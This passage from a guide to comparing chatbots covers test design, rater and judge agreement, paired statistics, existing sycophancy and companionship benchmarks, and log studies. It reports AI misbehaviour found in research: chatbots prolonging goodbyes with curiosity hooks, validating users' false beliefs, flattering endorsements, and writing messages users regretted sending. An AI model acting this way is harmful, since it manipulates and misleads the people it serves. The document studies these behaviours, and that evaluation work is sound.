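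Appeals to curiosity kept people talking longest without making them more likely to want to quit the app, so a company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would have no reason to remove them. In a third experiment, they worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on attachment. But participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and people who really need to leave may be harder to keep talking.

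Some last-minute remarks are important enough to delay a user who is leaving. For example, if a bike shop owner is about to sign a lease and the chatbot has just noticed that the lease has no break clause, it should say so. It can do this in the same message as its goodbye, so the owner doesn't have to ask what the problem is.

None of these experiments measured a decision. Suppose a user says goodbye and plans to wait until morning to decide, but the chatbot keeps them talking about the shop until midnight. Researchers could randomly vary how the chatbot responds to this kind of goodbye, then ask users the next morning what they had decided and whether they had talked to anyone else first.

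## Comparing chatbots on all six properties

Someone who has to choose between two chatbots can rarely afford a month-long trial of each. It is cheaper to put both through the same conversations, score their replies, and save the trials for the differences most likely to matter to users. The work has five steps:

1. Fix each chatbot's version, settings and memory.
2. Write cases for advice, coaching and company.
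3. Run each case over several turns, and more than once.
4. Have people and a model judge score the replies by a written rubric.
5. Test the most consequential differences on users.

### Fixing the version, settings and memory

The tester should record each chatbot's model version, personality setting, saved memories and system prompt, along with the date and whether the test used the app or the API. The simplest approach is to start every case with an empty memory, then repeat some cases with a fixed set of saved facts.

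Results for one version of a chatbot may not apply to the next. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on behaviours that help users stay in charge of their own lives. One was keeping social boundaries, for example when a user asks the chatbot to be their boyfriend. Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94% on this, and Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. Small changes to a prompt can also affect scores. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at asking clarifying questions, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the user's message, such as a word limit.

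A company can also update a chatbot without changing its name. If a tester runs one chatbot in May and the other in June, they could mistake the effects of an update for a difference between the two. Testers can guard against this by alternating between the chatbots on the same days and running the same 20 or so cases at the start and end of testing. Dated API versions are more stable, though they may not match the app.

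### Writing the cases

Each use needs its own cases, because the same reply can suit one and not another:

| Use | Example of a case | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A user with one month's savings wants to quit a council job to open a bike shop, and says it can't fail | Framing, expressed uncertainty |
| Coaching | A user who wants to get better at planning asks the chatbot to write the whole plan | Conversational guidance |
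| Company | A widower says goodnight and adds that nobody else talks to him | Responsiveness, conversational guidance |

In some cases the user should be right. Otherwise, a chatbot that disagrees with everyone will get the best score for resisting flattery.

Tests that use a single exchange miss a lot of chatbot behaviour. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, ran 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models and looked for 14 humanlike behaviours, such as claiming to have a body or expressing empathy. For nine of the 14, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. In FIGS, the test of sycophancy and coldness by Pulipaka and colleagues, 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the first of five replies, so a one-turn test would have missed them. Part of this is expected,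 since 80% would come later if failures were spread evenly, and the simulated users were told to keep pressing.

The tester can script the user's messages in advance or have a language model play the user. A script gives every chatbot the same messages, but a later line such as "You still haven't mentioned the lease" makes no sense if the chatbot has just mentioned it. A simulated user can react to each reply. Pulipaka and colleagues gave theirs a background, a texting style and a plan for five messages. But each chatbot then has a different conversation with the simulated user, so it is worth checking whether scripts and simulations rank the chatbots in the same order.

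Simulated users may not behave like real ones. In the test of humanlike behaviours, crowdworkers rated the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for seeming human and the chatbots 3.47. This shows that the simulated user wrote convincingly, but not that it would lose patience, change the subject or give in when a person would. The choice of simulator can also affect the result. When Pulipaka and colleagues tried three simulators, sycophancy rates stayed about the same, but chatbots were cold more often with the more capable simulators. A tester can run some cases with real people and compare how often real and simulated users object or leave.

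The way testers select cases can put one chatbot at a disadvantage. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two scenarios for each slot in their test. If DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed only one of them, they kept that one. This model was among the eight they compared, so its sycophancy rate of 42% is probably too high relative to the others. Selecting the scenarios with a model outside the comparison would have been fairer.

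A chatbot's results also vary from run to run. When the researchers repeated the whole test on three models, failure rates moved by 3 to 5 percentage points for sycophancy and by 4 to 11 for coldness, so a 4-point difference between two chatbots tested once each could easily be due to chance.

### Human raters and model judges

A rubric should ask about things raters can find in the transcript. For example, raters will answer "Did the chatbot state or imply that the user was in the right?" more consistently than "Was the chatbot sycophantic?" Raters should not know which chatbot wrote which reply.

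Suppose two people rate the same replies and agree on 85% of them, when they would agree on 55% by chance. Cohen's kappa is then

kappa = (0.85 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) = 0.67

so they achieved two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. Rating errors usually make differences between chatbots look smaller. If raters catch 90% of endorsements and wrongly mark 15% of the other replies as endorsements, a true gap of 12 points will appear as 12 × (0.90 − 0.15) = 9 points.

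A model judge can score thousands of replies, but the tester has to compare its scores with people's first. Pulipaka and colleagues measured agreement on sycophancy with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Their judge's agreement with people was 0.75 on the transcripts they used for validation and 0.63 on a separate set, while people's agreement with each other was 0.60. The drop from 0.75 to 0.63 shows why testers should keep some human ratings aside for a final check.

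An AI judge can agree with average human ratings more closely than individual people do, but this doesn't establish what the right score is. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their judge, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.58 against the average human rating, while individual people scored 0.32 against the average of the others. The low agreement among people may mean that they were careless or that they disagree about what respecting a user's agency involves.

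Judges may also favour replies written in their own style. Suppose two chatbots each endorse the user in 50% of cases, and the judge never marks an endorsement that isn't there. If the judge catches 95% of one chatbot's endorsements but only 75% of the other's, because the second chatbot words them as the judge would, the measured rates will be 47.5% and 37.5%, a 10-point difference that comes entirely from the judge. A single kappa for all replies could hide this, so testers should check the judge against people separately for each chatbot.

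Using several judges helps. Ibrahim and colleagues used models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as judges, and counted a behaviour only if at least two of them found it. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) also describes a panel of three judges. Another model broke ties, which occurred in about 1.6% of judgements on companionship. But a panel cannot correct a bias that all its members share, such as a bias towards long, tidy answers.

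### Is a 12-point difference real?

In an invented comparison, chatbot A endorses the user in 60% of 200 cases and chatbot B in 48% of 200. If the two sets of cases were independent samples, the standard error of the 12-point difference would be

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 200) = 0.0495, or about 5 points

and the 95% interval would be 12 ± 1.96 × 4.95, or about 2 to 22 points.

But if both chatbots answered the same 200 cases, the samples are not independent. Some users are plainly in the right, and both chatbots will endorse them. Others want to forge a signature, and neither will. The results might look like this:

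| | B endorses | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A endorses | 86 | 34 | 120 |
| A does not | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

Only the 44 cases on which the chatbots differ say anything about which one endorses users more. A paired analysis uses those cases:

standard error = √(34 + 10 − (34 − 10)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 0.032, or 3.2 points

The interval is now about 6 to 18 points. It is narrower because case difficulty affects both chatbots alike, and the first calculation wrongly treated that shared variation as noise. If the two chatbots' verdicts were independent, they would differ on about 101 cases, and pairing would not narrow the interval.

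Repeating each case five times gives 1,000 replies per chatbot, but there are still only 200 cases. Treating the replies as 1,000 independent cases would give an interval of about 8 to 16 points, which is too narrow. It is better to average the five replies to each case and compare the 200 pairs of averages. If 20 of the cases are versions of the bike shop story, the analysis should also treat those 20 as a group.

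A full comparison also makes false positives more likely. Testing six properties in three uses requires 18 comparisons. If the chatbots did not differ and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The tester should therefore choose the few most important comparisons in advance.

### What existing tests measure

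Testers can take some of their cases from existing tests. AnthroBench tests for humanlike behaviours. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests for companionship, using 368 messages of the kind people send to AI companions, such as telling the chatbot that it is the only one who understands them. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, which compares chatbots' personal advice with people's.

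| Test | What it scores | Who scores it | Evidence of effects on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTIMA, by Kaffee and colleagues | Single replies that deepen a bond with the user or set limits to it | One model judge | None reported |
| AnthroBench, by Ibrahim and colleagues | 14 humanlike behaviours over five turns | Three model judges, checked against people | Predicts how human a chatbot seems |
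| ELEPHANT, by Cheng and colleagues | Validation, moral endorsement, indirect language, indirect action, accepting the user's framing | GPT-4o, checked against three annotators | Separate experiments on moral endorsement only |
| HumanAgencyBench, by Sturgeon and colleagues | Six behaviours in replies to 3,000 single messages | o3, checked against crowdworkers | None reported |
| FIGS, by Pulipaka and colleagues | Sycophancy and coldness over five replies | One model judge, checked against people | None reported |

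AnthroBench is the only one of these whose developers tested it on people talking to a chatbot. In their test, 1,101 people talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first instructed to show many humanlike behaviours and the second to show few. People rated the first version 4.0 out of 5 for seeming human and the second 3.25. The developers deliberately made the two versions very different, so the result doesn't show that the smaller differences between real products matter. It also doesn't show whether humanlike behaviour affects people's decisions. Testers can learn more by measuring real products on the same scale as the chatbots used in a trial, as Kirk and colleagues did for relationship-seeking.

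INTIMA shows why testers should break results down by type of message. In tests of four models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship, but among the least likely to set limits when users revealed a vulnerability. Longer replies also received more labels of every kind, so a chatbot can appear both clingier and more careful just because it writes more.

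ELEPHANT's developers found that eight models validated users' feelings in 76% of replies to open-ended questions, compared with 22% for people. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for people. Pulipaka and colleagues object that the test counts appropriate sympathy as sycophancy, which could push developers towards colder chatbots. A later version of ELEPHANT has four dimensions, which *Sweet Talkers* (2026) applies to relationship advice. The paper explains that the moral dimension compares a model's verdicts on both sides of the same conflict. Its researchers had only one side of each story, so they had to score that dimension by hand.

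The 2025 version of ELEPHANT also included forum posts whose authors Reddit users had cleared, as well as posts whose authors they had blamed. When models had to answer with a bare verdict, two of them made very different mistakes:

| Model | Cleared posters whom Reddit blamed | Blamed posters whom Reddit cleared | Agreed with Reddit overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% | 68% |

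The second column suggests that Gemini was simply harsher, although it looks like a much better judge on the first column alone. A low score on one kind of sycophancy also doesn't guarantee a low score on another. Cheng and colleagues found Gemini the least sycophantic of their eight models, but they cite research by Fanous and colleagues that found it the most sycophantic on questions with a correct answer.

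HumanAgencyBench depends most on its developers' view of what is good for users. In one of its six parts, the user asks the chatbot to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer, and the chatbot loses points if it decides. Chatbots typically expressed hesitation and then made a recommendation, a reply that many users would probably consider good advice.

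Sturgeon and colleagues discourage people from using the test to rank chatbots. A ranking by total score can hide a low score on one property. Anthropic's models had the highest total but the lowest score for respecting users' unusual values, at 25% compared with 56% for Meta's. In the test of this property, a user might care more about palindromes than about money, and the chatbot had to help without steering them back towards the money.

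### Reddit's advice against AI's

People can also judge chatbots' advice directly. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 210 "experts", online workers with jobs such as teacher, therapist, personal trainer or recruiter. In the first study, 161 of them read posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. Each post came with four replies: the top-rated comment, another highly rated comment, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters did not know who had written each reply.

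Raters ranked both models above both Reddit comments. GPT-4o and GPT-5 did about equally well when raters chose the best reply overall. When raters considered the benefit over several months, GPT-4o ranked higher, but the difference was not significant. GPT-4o also got slightly better ratings than GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy.

In the second study, 49 raters compared replies that an AI had revised. A Reddit comment that the AI had improved by itself came first for "best overall", while an improved GPT-4o reply came first for long-term benefit. Reddit comments that the AI had revised to follow the first group's suggestions came last on both questions.

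Length may explain part of this. The Reddit comments averaged 113 words before revision, 120 after the AI followed the raters' suggestions, and 317 after it revised them on its own. GPT-4o's original replies averaged 191. Raters may have preferred more thorough advice, or taken length as a sign of effort. They also judged single replies to other people's problems, and nobody followed the advice, so their ratings of "long-term benefit" were guesses. The studies are decent evidence that readers prefer AI advice on self-discipline to popular Reddit comments, but weak evidence that it works better.

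### Observing real conversations

Invented cases can't show how often a problem occurs in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and universities, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that users would come to believe false things or leave moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. To protect privacy, language models rated the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones.

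A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. At least a moderate risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

Several of the patterns involve the chatbot's manner. False beliefs most often arose when Claude validated what the user already thought, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and next most often when it made precise claims about things nobody could know. Claude also labelled absent partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and wrote complete personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Some users later regretted sending them, and one summary quotes the phrase "it wasn't me".

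In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A company that relied on ratings would therefore have trouble finding these conversations. Their share of the set rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of users giving feedback may have changed over that time.

The rates are uncertain. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Signs of actual false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message won't tell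 the chatbot.

Logs also lack a comparison group. Someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them may have believed it before opening Claude, and a tester can't tell from the logs what that person would have done without Claude. Logs are most useful for choosing test cases. A tester who learns that people often ask Claude to write messages to an ex-partner can write 50 cases based on that request.

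Outside researchers usually can't see a company's logs, but they can ask users to donate their chat histories. Nguyen and colleagues used chats from a survey in which only 167 of 303 Replika and Character.AI users agreed to donate, and 130 of those sent usable histories.

### From scores to a trial, and to one page

Whether a difference in scores is worth testing on users depends on its size, how often the situation arises and how much harm a bad reply could do. Suppose 2% of a million weekly conversations concern a conflict with a partner, and chatbot A endorses the user 12 percentage points more often than B. That makes 2,400 extra endorsements a week, some of which could damage a relationship. This difference should probably be tested before a larger one that matters less, such as a 40-point difference in emoji use.

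For the trial, the tester could randomly assign people with a real conflict to chatbot A or B, then ask them two weeks later whether they had talked to the other person. This would show which chatbot led more people to do so, but not whether framing was the reason.

The results should fit on one page. At the top go the versions, dates, settings, number of cases and repeats, and the judge's agreement with people. Each property then gets a main figure and at least one other that would reveal its cost:

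| Property | Main figure | Figure to put beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Net bias towards the user when the two sides swap places | Share of all verdicts that change, in either direction |
| Tone | How often raters find it the warmer of the two | Factual errors and cold replies when users are upset |
| Perceived authority | How often users accept its wrong advice | How often they accept its right advice |
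| Expressed uncertainty | Calibration error | How well its hedges separate right answers from wrong ones |
| Responsiveness | How far users feel understood | Attachment after several weeks |
| Conversational guidance | Share of replies with questions, instructions and suggestions | Share of goodbyes it tries to prolong |

Every figure needs an interval and a note of whether it comes from transcripts or from users. If nobody has tested a property on users, the space for its user result should stay blank, because a model judge's score for "sounds authoritative" doesn't measure whether people defer to the chatbot.

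The page should not give each chatbot a total score. A chatbot with 90 for warmth and 50 for accuracy has the same average as one with 70 for both, but someone asking about a drug dose should choose the more accurate one. A lonely person who wants to talk about their day might reasonably prefer the warmer one.
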